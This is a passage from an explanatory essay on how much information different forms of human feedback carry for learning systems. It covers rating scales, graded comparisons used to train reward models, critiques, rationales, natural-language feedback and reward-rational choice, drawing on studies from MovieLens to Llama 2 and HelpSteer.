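This requires that the noise in the two ratings is independent and that the preference does not change in between. Independence matters more, because without it the estimate can exceed the true value. A viewer may remember giving the film four stars and repeat the number, or she may give almost everything four stars while other people are stricter. In both cases her ratings agree for reasons unrelated to how much she likes the film. If her preference changes, the two ratings agree less, so the estimate falls further below the information the first rating carried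 about her preference at the time, but it remains a lower bound.

The ratings came from an earlier experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation website. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested three scales there: like or dislike, −3 to 3 without a zero, and five stars with half-star steps. Sami (2009) reports in a set of lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations*, that people were consistent about 60% of the time when they rated a film again. Kluver and colleagues obtained the following estimates from these data.

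| Scale | Nominal capacity | Information shared by two ratings | Share of nominal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 bit | 0.423 bits | 42% |
| 6 points | 2.58 bits | 0.825 bits | 32% |
| 10 points | 3.32 bits | 0.813 bits | 24% |

Going from two levels to six nearly doubles the information, but going from six to ten adds none. The small drop at ten levels is probably not meaningful, since Kluver and colleagues give no margins of error with these figures. The scales also differ in more than their number of levels, and a scale of negative and positive numbers with no zero may prompt different ratings than a row of stars.

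Because the figures are lower bounds, one could suspect that the bound is looser for some scales than for others and that this produces the pattern. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose people use thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally often and their errors are random. If two thumbs share 0.423 bits, they agree 86% of the time, each is right 93% of the time, and each carries 0.62 bits about the preference. For the finer scales, suppose that preferences and noise follow a normal distribution and that r is the correlation between two ratings of the same film. Then

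- information shared by two ratings = −½ log₂(1 − r²)
- information in one rating about the preference = −½ log₂(1 − r)

A shared 0.82 bits corresponds to r = 0.82, and one rating then carries about 1.25 bits. This is twice as much as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries, nearly the same ratio as in the table. Only the ratio deserves much weight, because film ratings are not normally distributed and people do not give thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally often.

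Even 1.25 bits is less than half of what Miller's subjects transmitted on average. This is partly because people find films harder to place on a scale than tones, and partly because the experimenters spaced their tones to get the most information from listeners. A recommendation site can't control which films people rate. Most people choose films they expect to like, so their opinions of the films they rate vary less.

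Kluver and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they varied the number of levels on the rating scale. The information per rating rose with the number of levels, up to a ceiling. More noise lowered the ceiling, and finer differences in the underlying preferences raised it. They found a similar pattern in the information that recommendations give the user. Using joke ratings from the Jester dataset, they calculated how much information a predicted rating carries about the person's actual rating. Predictions on a finer scale carried more, up to a limit that depended on the scale of the ratings the system had learned from. The limit was highest when those ratings had ten levels, although they tested scales with up to 100.

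### Bits per second

Finer scales could still be a poor use of people's time. In February 2010, Sparling and Sen ran an online survey to measure how much longer they take. It was completed by 348 people and yielded 12,847 ratings. Each participant used four scales in random order: a "like" button with no negative counterpart, thumbs up or down, five stars and a slider with 100 positions. They rated films on two of the scales and the helpfulness of Amazon product reviews on the other two. Each page showed 20 films or seven reviews, and the researchers divided the time people spent on the page by the number of items.

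| Scale | Films | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Like" button | 3.12 s | 13.59 s |
| Thumbs up or down | 3.91 s | 15.47 s |
| Five stars | 4.09 s | 16.39 s |
| 100-point slider | 5.13 s | 17.06 s |

Finer scales took longer, but the difference between thumbs and five stars was small and, across both kinds of item, not statistically significant. The slider took 31% longer than thumbs for films but only 10% longer for reviews. Sparling and Sen suggest that people first recall or read the item and then rate it, and that the scale mainly affects the second step. Recalling a film takes a moment, whereas reading a review takes up most of the time whichever scale is used. Likewise, if an annotator spends three minutes reading a language model's answer, an extra second on the scale adds almost nothing to the total time, so saving time is a weak reason to offer only two options.

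The researchers also tried to measure mental effort. A button in the corner of the page slowly turned red, and participants had to click it when they noticed. People who are concentrating hard should react later. Participants reacted fastest with the "like" button, and there was no clear difference among the other three scales. In the final questionnaire, participants rated how much they liked using each scale. Out of 5, the average was 4.17 for five stars, 3.48 for thumbs, 2.78 for the "like" button and 2.56 for the slider.

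Kluver and colleagues combined these times with their own estimates:

bits per second = bits per rating × ratings per second

Thumbs yield 0.423 bits every 3.91 seconds, or 0.108 bits per second. Kluver and colleagues give 0.188 for the ten-point scale, which is 74% more. That figure implies 4.33 seconds per rating, but Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale. Kluver and colleagues probably interpolated between the times for five stars and the slider in proportion to the logarithm of the number of levels, which gives the same number. The result doesn't depend much on this estimate. If a ten-point rating took as long as the slider, the rate would still be 0.158 bits per second, and a rating would have to take about 7.5 seconds for the rate to fall to that of thumbs. By the same interpolation, the six-point scale would reach about 0.20 bits per second.

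These rates are estimates that combine two studies of different people. The bits come from MovieLens users whose ratings Cosley and colleagues published in 2003, and the seconds come from survey participants seven years later who earned points for rating quickly. Hurried people may rate less consistently, so their ratings may have carried fewer bits than the MovieLens ones. The times also cover every item on the page, including films that people skipped because they had not seen them. Participants rated 74% of the items with thumbs and 68% with the slider, so the time per rating given probably rises more steeply with the number of levels than the table suggests.

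A proper test would randomly assign people to different scales, have them rate the same films twice, some time apart, and record how consistent their ratings were and how long rating took. Kluver and colleagues describe this experiment in their 2012 slides and add that nobody had run it. Nobody appears to have published one since. A year later, several of the same researchers tested rating interfaces in *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy* (Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues, 2013). They found that people rate more consistently when the interface shows them exemplars, which are other items to compare the new one with. Exemplars help by making a rating more like a comparison, and we can learn little from this result about how many levels a scale should have.

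The rate in bits per second also assumes that people spend a fixed amount of time giving feedback. Users of a website can leave whenever they like, so a scale that puts some of them off may lose more information than it gains. *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance* (2022) varied both the number of levels and the probability that a rating exists. Coarser ratings changed the quality of the recommendations for some algorithms, but in most cases even a small drop in the number of ratings mattered more. This result supports the use of simple buttons on websites, where people may choose not to answer. It doesn't contradict the estimates of Kluver and colleagues, which measure how much information a rating carries once somebody gives it. Those estimates apply more closely to paid annotators, who have to answer every question.

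### Graded comparisons

In a graded comparison, a rater says which of two outputs is better and by how much. A strict rater and a generous one can agree on which output is better but might disagree on whether it is "much better" or only "better".

Even an unreliable grade can be informative. Suppose a learner knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap is small (people choose A 60% of the time) or large (they choose it 90% of the time). If both are equally likely beforehand, seeing one person choose between A and B provides 0.09 bits about the size of the gap. A grade of "small" or "large" that is right three times out of four provides 0.19 bits, about twice as much, and the learner gets it in addition to the choice.

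Robotics researchers have used a continuous version. Nils Wilde and others (2021), in a paper on learning reward functions from scale feedback, show the user two robot trajectories and a slider between them. The further she moves the slider towards one trajectory, the more strongly she prefers it. The benefit is easiest to see if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Write w for the list of weights and Δ for the differences between the two trajectories on each feature. A plain choice tells the learner only that

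w · Δ > 0

which rules out half of all possible weightings at best. An exact slider position s tells it that

w · Δ = s

with the strength of preference at the end of the slider as the unit. With three features, three exact slider answers are enough to determine the weights, provided that the pairs differ in independent ways. Three plain choices only narrow the weights down to one of eight regions. Real slider positions are noisy, so the advantage is smaller in practice, and Wilde and others build this noise into their model. In their simulations the robot learned better from the slider than from plain choices, and two studies with human users pointed in the same direction.

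The equation also depends on how people use the slider. If someone pushes it to the end for every clear preference, her answers distinguish only weak preferences from strong ones. If she uses only the middle third, the learner has to detect that her unit differs from other people's. An unusual unit need not be a problem when one person teaches one robot and uses the unit consistently, but when a team of annotators trains one language model, the learner has to estimate each annotator's unit separately.

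For language models, developers have mostly used a few verbal grades. Meta's Llama 2 (2023), by now an old model, is a well-documented example. Annotators chose the better of two responses and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included being unsure). With two directions and four grades there are eight possible answers, so the nominal capacity is 3 bits instead of 1. Meta's developers put the grade into the training of the reward model as a margin m:

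loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the two r terms are the reward model's scores for the responses. Without a margin, a model that scores the chosen response one point higher has a loss of 0.31. A margin of one raises that loss to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Pairs marked "significantly better" had the largest margin, and pairs marked "negligibly better" had none.

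Llama 2's reward model for helpfulness agreed with the annotators on about 80% of the pairs with the strongest grade and about 55% of those with the weakest, so the grades did carry information about how clear-cut a preference was. But the margins raised overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, and they helped mainly on pairs that were already easy to tell apart. The developers also chose the sizes of the margins themselves, counting "significantly better" three times as much as "slightly better", although the annotators' four phrases gave only an order.

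NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset (2024) has both ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five ratings with five levels each have a nominal capacity of 11.6 bits, though the attributes overlap, and Miller's results imply that people would judge each attribute less precisely when rating five at once than when rating only one. Annotators later compared the two responses to each prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

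The researchers who built it also tried another way of using the grade, in which it multiplies the loss:

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A pair with grade 3 then counts as much as three identical pairs with grade 1, as if three people had made the same choice. In their tests, this worked better than using the margin or ignoring the grade, even though the annotators had not said how many people would agree with them. HelpSteer3 (2025) extends the graded comparisons to more than 40,000 examples, including programming, science and languages other than English.

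## The view that people need to say what is wrong and how to fix it

A graded comparison shows how much better one response is than another, but not what makes it better. Supporters of critiques and corrections consider this the more serious gap. They argue that a person who rejects an output often knows which part is wrong, why, and what should be there instead. A finer scale doesn't let her express any of this.

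The limit follows from what ratings and comparisons measure. Both depend on the overall value v that the person places on an output. Write F for the fault in the output and A for her answer. By the data processing inequality,

I(F; A) ≤ I(F; v)

Suppose the bridge summary has one fault, which is equally likely to be a wrong date, a missing fact or a clumsy opening, and the reader would mind each equally. The summary is then worth the same to the reader in all three cases, so a rating of its value contains no information about which fault it has, however fine the scale. Three buttons labelled with the faults could convey 1.58 bits about which one it is.

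When experts talk to developers in person, they can name faults directly. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which machine-learning specialists sorted proteins into groups and then met biochemists to discuss the result. The biochemists pointed out when two proteins did not belong together or a group was too small, and the specialists adjusted the algorithm accordingly. Most users of a learning system have no specialist to talk to and can give only the feedback that the interface allows.

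### A robot that only accepted rewards

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people teach when the feedback format doesn't let them give advice. Players taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to find the right order of steps, such as putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them and moving the batter to a tray for the oven. It learned by trial and error, with between two and seven possible actions at each step. Players dragged the mouse up to reward the robot or down to punish it, and a longer drag gave a larger reward or punishment. They could also attach a reward to an object to show that the reward was about what Sophie had done with it. The instructions made clear that players could not tell Sophie which action to take.

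Of 18 players, 15 tried anyway, by rewarding the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf is no progress towards a cake, so they probably wanted Sophie to pick up the bowl and were not praising anything it had done. The learning algorithm could not interpret the reward that way and credited it to the last action. If Sophie had just put down the eggs, it learned that putting down the eggs was good.

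In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also report that about 70% of the rewards in the same game were positive. Most players gave more praise than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Players also changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

Thomaz and Breazeal then added a separate channel for advice. Sophie paused briefly before each action, and the player could click on an object to limit Sophie's choice to actions that involved it. Rewards worked as before. The table compares players who had both channels with players who had only rewards.

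| Average needed to teach the task | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice runs | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed runs | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% |

Pointing at an object helps so much because it can give a robot more information than marking an action as good or bad. Suppose six actions are possible and one is right. If the robot tries one at random and a reliable teacher judges it, the robot gains an average of 0.65 bits about which action is right. The gain is small because the answer is usually "bad", which rules out only one action. A click on an object that leaves two possible actions provides 1.58 bits, and the robot gets them before it has made a mistake.

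The groups were small, with fewer than 30 players in total. Guidance also let players steer the robot past dead ends, so some of the reduction in actions may come from control over its behaviour rather than better teaching. The player's skill mattered at least as much as the format. An expert user who trained the robot 20 times needed 152 actions on average with rewards alone and 93 with guidance. Even with rewards alone, the expert needed fewer than half as many actions as novices did with guidance, presumably because an expert knows how the algorithm uses a reward.

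In later work, Thomaz and Breazeal added a button for encouragement, and players then used the reward signal less often to cheer the robot on. The rewards came closer to being judgments of the last action, as the algorithm assumed they were. Giving people a separate way to send one kind of message can therefore improve the feedback they give through another channel, and this would be true even if the learner ignored the new button.

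### What people offer when the format is open

Sophie's players could give advice only through a reward signal. People who can choose how to teach seem to rely much less on scores. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught a simulated drone and could at any time demonstrate a mission, give feedback or provide an example of a concept. A hidden person controlled the drone's responses. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally gave it after teaching in one of the other ways.

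Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, collected feedback on paper instead of through an interface. They had two standard programs sort 122 emails belonging to an employee of the energy company Enron into four folders: personal, job applications, bankruptcy and company news. They printed each email with the chosen folder and a short explanation of the choice, such as a list of the words that had counted most. Thirteen students went through the printouts with pens for three blocks of 15 minutes. The students corrected the folder where they thought it was wrong, and could say, write or draw anything that might improve the program.

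A normal email program would have recorded only the corrected folder, which carries at most two bits. The students also produced 331 criticisms and suggestions, or about one every 1.8 minutes for each person, while sorting the email at the same time. (Amershi and colleagues give a figure of about 500 for this study, which seems to include compliments and expressions of confusion.)

| What the student proposed | Share of suggestions |
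|---|---|
| Look for different words | 53% |
| Give a word more or less weight | 12% |
| Read the text differently, for example by recognising web addresses | 10% |
| Combine clues, such as a first and a last name | 5% |
| Use relations, such as which email this one replies to | 4% |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm itself | 16% |

Correcting the folder an email was put in gives a program the right answer for that one email. One student suggested "qualifications" as a clue to job applications, and a program can apply that clue to every email containing the word. The program would have to see several such emails in their correct folders, and find that little else explained where they belonged, to learn the same thing without the student's suggestion. The main reason to expect more from a critique than its length suggests is that a few words can describe a rule that covers many cases.

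Stumpf and colleagues estimated that standard algorithms could take in 27% of the suggestions without major changes. Another 24% also required common-sense knowledge about which words belong to which topics, and the rest needed new research. These proportions depend more on the email classifiers of 2007 than on people. A present-day language model already associates "qualifications" with job applications, so people would need to give it fewer hints of that kind, but they would still have to specify who matters at a particular company.

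A follow-up, *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008), let people change the program's keywords while it was learning. The changes improved accuracy overall, but they often caused large swings in the program's behaviour at the start, when it had seen few emails. A rule that covers many cases does more damage than a wrong label if the rule is mistaken or the program gives it too much weight.

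People may also want to tell a system which errors they mind most. Most users would rather see some spam in their inbox than lose a real message to the spam folder, but labels on individual emails do not express this preference. Amershi and colleagues describe ManiMatrix, a tool that shows a table of how often a classifier confuses each category with every other. The user clicks on a cell to ask for fewer errors of that kind, the system recalculates its decisions, and the table shows which other errors have become more common. People with no background in machine learning were quickly able to change the classifier as they wanted. The format has only two arrows per cell, which shows that a simple format can be expressive if its designer has chosen the right question.

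### Critiques in recommender systems

Recommender system researchers have worked with critiques since the 1990s. Entree, an early system for finding restaurants in Chicago, had buttons such as "cheaper" and "quieter". A session with such a system goes as follows.

1. The person describes roughly what she wants, and the system shows her an item that comes close.
2. She accepts the item or presses a button such as "cheaper".
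3. The system removes all the items that are not cheaper. From the rest, it shows her the one most similar to the last item.
4. She continues until she finds something she likes or gives up.

A unit critique is a button for a single feature. A compound critique, such as "cheaper and lighter", covers several features at once. In other systems, the person composes her own critique or types it in ordinary language.

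Suppose a shop stocks 64 laptops, one for each combination of four prices, four weights and four screen sizes. A customer wants one of them, and the system has no information about which one. It shows her a laptop with the right weight and screen size but the second-highest price, and she wants a lower price. Assume she makes no mistakes. If she rates the laptop, she gives it one star plus one more for each correct feature. If she chooses between two laptops, she picks the one with more correct features and tosses a coin if they tie. The number of laptops that remain possible depends on the form of her answer.

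| Her answer | Laptops left out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-down, because it isn't the one she wants | 63 |
| She picks it over a laptop that differs in all three features | 42 |
| "Cheaper" | 32 |
| Three stars out of four | 9 |
| "Like this, but cheaper" | 2 |

The rating does surprisingly well. Three stars mean that exactly one feature is wrong, which leaves nine laptops, three with a different price, three with a different weight and three with a different screen. But this inference requires knowing how she awards stars. If her rating could be one star too high or too low, 37 laptops remain, which is more than after she presses "cheaper". Such errors are common, as the repeated ratings on MovieLens showed. People presumably make mistakes with critiques too, but someone who thinks a laptop costs too much is unlikely to press "more expensive".

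In this example "cheaper" conveys one bit, which is the most a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can convey. The thumbs-down conveys only 0.02 bits because it answers a question whose answer the system could already predict. The critique conveys more because the customer, who knows which question is worth asking, chooses the question as well as the answer.

In the last row, the system narrows the choice to two laptops by treating the weight and the screen as right because she did not complain about them. If she mentioned the price first only because it annoyed her most, the laptop she wants may not be one of the two. Entree and its successors avoid this risk by treating the critique as a strict condition and similarity in the other features as a preference.

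Finding one laptop among 64 takes six critiques if each critique halves the number left, or three if each is a compound critique on two features that leaves a quarter. Real sessions can take much longer. When a user presses "cheaper", a system that looks for the most similar item may show a laptop that costs only slightly less, so somebody who wants the cheapest one may have to press the button repeatedly.

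Compound critiques help with this, but only if they suit the items that are left. A fixed button for "cheaper and lighter" is useless once all the remaining cheap laptops are heavy. In *Dynamic Critiquing* (2004), James Reilly and others therefore generate new buttons in each cycle. The system compares every remaining item with the one on the screen and records which features are higher and which are lower. It then finds common combinations of these differences with an algorithm called Apriori. A person looking for a car might see one button for a smaller engine, better fuel economy and a higher environmental rating. Such buttons reduced the average number of recommendation cycles by up to 40%. They also show her which features tend to go together, so she may learn something about the market. But each cycle takes longer to read, so the time saved is probably less than 40%.

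The customer could also pick the best of several laptops on the screen. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show whether she picked one for its price or its display. McGinty and Smyth (2006), in *Adaptive Selection*, examined this format alongside critiquing. Their method keeps her last pick on the screen with the new suggestions. If she picks it again, none of the new items was an improvement, so the system shows more varied ones. If she picks a new item, the system looks for others like it. McGinty and Smyth report that this greatly improved the recommender's performance under several conditions. A system can thus make up for part of the information missing from a plain choice by selecting carefully which items to show. A test that pairs plain choices with badly chosen items will therefore exaggerate the advantage of critiques.

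Most of these comparisons counted cycles, which doesn't show whether people chose the right item. Li Chen and Pearl Pu examined the quality of people's decisions in three user trials, reported in *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* (2008). People decided more accurately when they could critique any of several items than when they saw only one, particularly in the first cycle. Having several items to critique also saved them effort in later cycles. People were most confident in their decisions and most inclined to return when a system both suggested critiques and let them write their own. Suggested critiques are quick to use but limited to what the system offers, so it makes sense that people also want to write their own.

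People like giving critiques. Amershi and colleagues describe an addition to MovieLens that let people respond to a recommended film with requests such as "less violent", using tags that other users had given to films. In a study, 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the website to keep it. Their approval doesn't show that the system learned more from critiques, and the same is true of the 101-point scale that people thought expressed their feelings best.

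### Marked passages and free language

To build a menu of critiques, a designer must know the relevant features in advance. This is easy for laptops, which have prices and weights, but nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a text. One solution is to let people point at the text itself. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko had annotators label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the passages, called rationales, that justified the label.

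The learner gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. If the total is positive, it classifies the review as positive. Write w for the list of weights and x for the words in a positive review. To use a rationale, the learner makes a second version of the review, v, without the highlighted passage. It then looks for weights that satisfy, as far as possible,

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

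where μ is a fixed positive number. In other words, the review should look clearly less positive without the passage. A bare label tells the learner only that the total should be positive, and it can satisfy that by giving weight to any words that happen to be in the review, such as the name of an actor.

Highlighting roughly doubled the time annotators spent on a review. The extra time is worthwhile if one review with rationales teaches the learner more than two reviews with labels alone, and Zaidan and others argue that this will sometimes be the case. Their classifier did become more accurate with rationales. Doubling is not a large increase, considering that annotators often highlighted several passages. They already have to find evidence in the review to choose a label, and highlighting it takes little more than a movement of the mouse. Rationales would add more work for judgements that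 people make at a glance, because they would first have to work out their reasons.

An annotator can use a rationale to show where the evidence is, but she needs language to explain what the passage means or to mention something that is missing from the text. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021), by Theodore Sumers and others, studied what people say when they can teach in any words they like. A teacher and a learner played a game in which the learner collected objects of different shapes and colours. Only the teacher knew what each kind of object was worth. After watching the learner play, the teacher typed a message.

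The messages fell into three types, and each one refers to something different. An evaluation such as "good job" is about what the learner has just done. An instruction such as "get the blue squares" is about what it should do next. A description such as "pink circles are bad" is about a kind of object, whether or not the learner has touched one. To learn from a message, the program first works out which features it refers to and how positive its wording is. It treats the second quantity as a noisy measurement of the value of those features:

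sentiment = w · φ + noise

Here φ lists the features that the message refers to, and w lists their values. The program estimates w by linear regression, much as it would from numerical ratings. Unlike a rating, which always concerns the behaviour the learner has just shown, a sentence lets the teacher address whichever feature the learner has misunderstood. A program of this kind learned successfully in games with human teachers. A second version, which also made assumptions about what teachers leave out, performed nearly as well as human learners.

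Language is better than demonstration for teaching some things, but not everything. In *Show or Tell?* (2023), Sumers and others asked 416 people to teach or learn a concept through language or demonstrations. Language worked better for complex concepts. To find out why, they ran a second experiment with 568 people and removed the shapes and colours of the objects from the teacher's screen. This severely impaired teaching by language but not teaching by demonstration. Language apparently did well because teachers could state a rule in terms of shapes and colours, whereas a learner who sees only examples has to infer the rule. When people have no words for the features that matter, demonstrations are the safer format. This is often the case in robotics, where pushing a robot's arm onto a better path is easier than describing the path.

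Some chatbot users give feedback in the text box without being asked. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend looked for such feedback in a public collection of conversations with language models and found explicit feedback in up to 30% of the conversations they annotated. Users rephrased their requests, pointed out errors, supplied correct answers or asked for clarification, and some expressed approval. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons would have recorded most of this feedback only as a thumbs-down, without the users' corrections or questions.

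*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson and others, 2025) tests a tool for correcting language models more directly. The tool displays the messages that a team of AI agents exchange while working on a task. The user can go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. In a study with 14 participants, people used edits to make instructions more specific, simplify them or change the agents' plan, and they found it important to be able to return to an earlier point. Such an edit shows which step went wrong and what should have happened instead, and the user can see at once whether it helps. But it affects only the current task. The study is evidence about what people want to change, but it does not show that a model can learn from their changes.

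### Effort, skill and ambiguity

An obvious objection is that comments take annotators much longer than comparisons. *Mixed Modality Interaction in Conversational Recommender Systems* addresses a similar problem in recommenders, where free text is flexible but slower than clicking. It proposes letting people click on parts of a recommendation or of the system's reply and change them directly, while keeping the text box for everything else. So far, this has been tested only with videos of prototypes.

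Whether people make the effort depends on what they get out of it. Amershi and colleagues draw on research showing that office workers write small programs, such as spreadsheet macros, when they expect a program to save them more work than it takes to write. By the same reasoning, someone will explain an error to an email program she uses every day, but not to a website she is visiting once. This limits what one can conclude from Stumpf's students, who had agreed to spend the session giving feedback. Most of the chatbot conversations that Don-Yehiya and others annotated contained no explicit feedback, although users could have typed it at any time.

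Richer formats also require more skill. Amershi and colleagues describe a text classifier that let people ask why it had chosen one topic over another. It showed them a bar chart of how strongly it associated certain words with each topic, and they could adjust the bars. Most participants made the classifier significantly more accurate, but all of them had difficulties. They had trouble finding the right words to adjust among thousands, and did not understand why changing one word affected seemingly unrelated texts. Giving a correction can be even harder, because the person has to find the error and know what is right. Developers interviewed by Epperson and others had trouble finding errors in long exchanges between agents.

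Even people who correct a system confidently can be wrong. Stumpf's students disagreed with the program about 28% of the emails. If the email owner's filing is taken as correct, they were right on about 22% of the emails and wrong on about 6%, so roughly one in five of their corrections made things worse. That is a high error rate for feedback that a learner might treat as certain. But the students were sorting a stranger's email, and he may have misfiled some of it. A person correcting her own system would know better what she wanted.

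The third problem is ambiguity. For 19% of the suggestions, Stumpf and colleagues could not name the kind of knowledge behind them, usually because the comment was too vague. Some complaints were also about things the program hadn't done. One student objected that it had relied on the single word "points", when it had used all the words in the email and the explanation had shown only a few of them. A learner that took this complaint literally would have tried to correct a fault it didn't have.

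A number is less likely to be misunderstood in this way, but mainly because it leaves out what the person was trying to explain in the comment. Even a vague comment such as "too technical" rules out most of the things that could be wrong with a text. But it usually doesn't show how much the fault matters, which ratings and graded comparisons convey well. Amershi and colleagues conclude that richer interaction often helps but sometimes hinders people or makes the learner less accurate, and that designers have to test each new interface with the people who will use it.

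## The view that information depends on how the learner reads the answer

When players rewarded an untouched bowl while teaching the cake-baking robot Sophie, the learning algorithm credited the reward to the robot's last action. A different algorithm could have taken the reward as a request to pick up the bowl, and would have learned more from the same mouse movements. Some researchers therefore look for the limit in how the learner interprets feedback. To use an answer, a learner must assume something about why the person gave that answer and not another. The mutual information between the answer and what the person wants is how much the learner gains on average if its assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, the learner gains less and can end up further from the truth than before it asked.

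### Every answer as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats all feedback as a choice, including feedback that people wouldn't think of as one. To interpret it, a designer has to specify two things. The choice set contains everything the person could have answered or done. The grounding function links each option to a behaviour, because a reward function scores behaviours and can't score a sentence or the press of a button. The model then assumes that the person picks option c from the choice set C with probability

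P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β · r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′ in C)

Here r is the reward function, ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c stands for, and β is the rationality parameter. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each candidate reward function:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r)

The learner multiplies its earlier belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the answer under that candidate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the learner assumes that the person never makes mistakes, it discards every reward function under which another option would have been better than the one the person chose.

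The paper illustrates this with a robot that must cross a grid with a rug in the way. The reward function has three weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Suppose the person never makes mistakes and wants the robot to go around the rug.

- In a comparison, she sees one path over the rug and one around it, both ending at the goal. Her choice eliminates the half of the possible reward functions in which going on the rug is good.
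- In a demonstration, she could have shown any path, including paths that graze the rug and paths that never reach the goal. The robot can also rule out that she likes a dirty rug or dislikes the goal.
- In a correction, she pushes the robot off its planned path. The robot learns about the rug and the dirt but nothing about the goal, because every path she could have produced by pushing ends there.

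If each of these conclusions settles the sign of one weight, the comparison leaves half of the reward functions (1 bit), the correction a quarter (2 bits) and the demonstration an eighth (3 bits). The person may have ended up with the same path around the rug each time, but the robot learns different amounts from it because she passed over different alternatives.

The same recipe covers feedback that looks nothing like a choice.

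| What the person does | What else she could have done | Behaviour her answer stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | The path so far, then standing still |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it by a different amount | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | Any path that avoids the rug |
| Leaves a carpet spotless | Walked across it | Past routes that went around the carpet |

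Choice sets are especially helpful for interpreting language. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. If the choice set includes "stand still", the robot can infer that the person didn't want that. The format a person picks can also be informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably thought that no small correction would help.

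### Two readings of one thumbs-down

Suppose a summary of the bridge article is well written but has the wrong year, and a reader gives it a thumbs-down. The system's earlier summaries had correct dates but clumsy prose, so she expected another like them. The learner starts with three equally likely ideas about what she values and assumes that β is 1.

The learner can read a person's thumbs-down on a summary as "this is bad", meaning that she compared the summary with a neutral standard worth 0. The probability of a thumbs-down is then 1 / (1 + exp(v)), where v is the value of the summary to her. The learner can also read it as "this is worse than I expected", which replaces v in the formula with v minus the value to her of the summary she expected.

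| What the reader may value | Value of this summary | Value of the expected summary | Belief after "this is bad" | Belief after "worse than expected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly accuracy | 1 | 3 | 26% | 59% |
| Mainly style | 4 | 2 | 2% | 8% |
| Only flawless summaries | −1 | −1 | 72% | 33% |

For example, a reader who mainly values accuracy would press thumbs-down 27% of the time under the first reading and 88% of the time under the second. If she presses it, the learner using the first reading infers that she probably dislikes both kinds of summary equally, so it has little reason to start checking dates. Under the second reading, it infers that she most likely cares about accuracy and may have quite liked the summary she rejected.

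*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* uses the second reading for rewards and punishments, because studies have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. This reading depends on what the person expected, which the learner usually can't observe.

### Options the person did not have

A learner watching a demonstration isn't told which options the person had, so it has to guess them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If she saw only the packet she bought, the formula gives her purchase a probability of 1 under every reward function, so the robot should have learned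 nothing from it.

They tested such errors with simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. From each demonstration, the robot inferred the reward function once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one. Regret is the reward the robot lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first. It can be negative, since a wrong inference sometimes leads to a better route by chance. In the table, "best option" means the best option in either the real choice set or the one the robot assumed.

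| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and some she lacked | Yes | 0.00 |
| All of hers and more | No | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and some she lacked | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two choice sets turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the two kinds of error cancel on average if the person would give the same answer from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

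The last row includes cases in which the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person has only two routes to choose from, both long and full of lava, and she shows the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the worse route but thinks she could have taken several short routes without lava. Her route then looks like the worst option she had, so the robot concludes that she wants long routes and lava.

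Wrongly assuming that a person considered even one extra option can mislead a robot. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end, and she had to cross lava to get there. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. It therefore took her demonstration as a rejection of that route, which resulted in a regret of 0.67.

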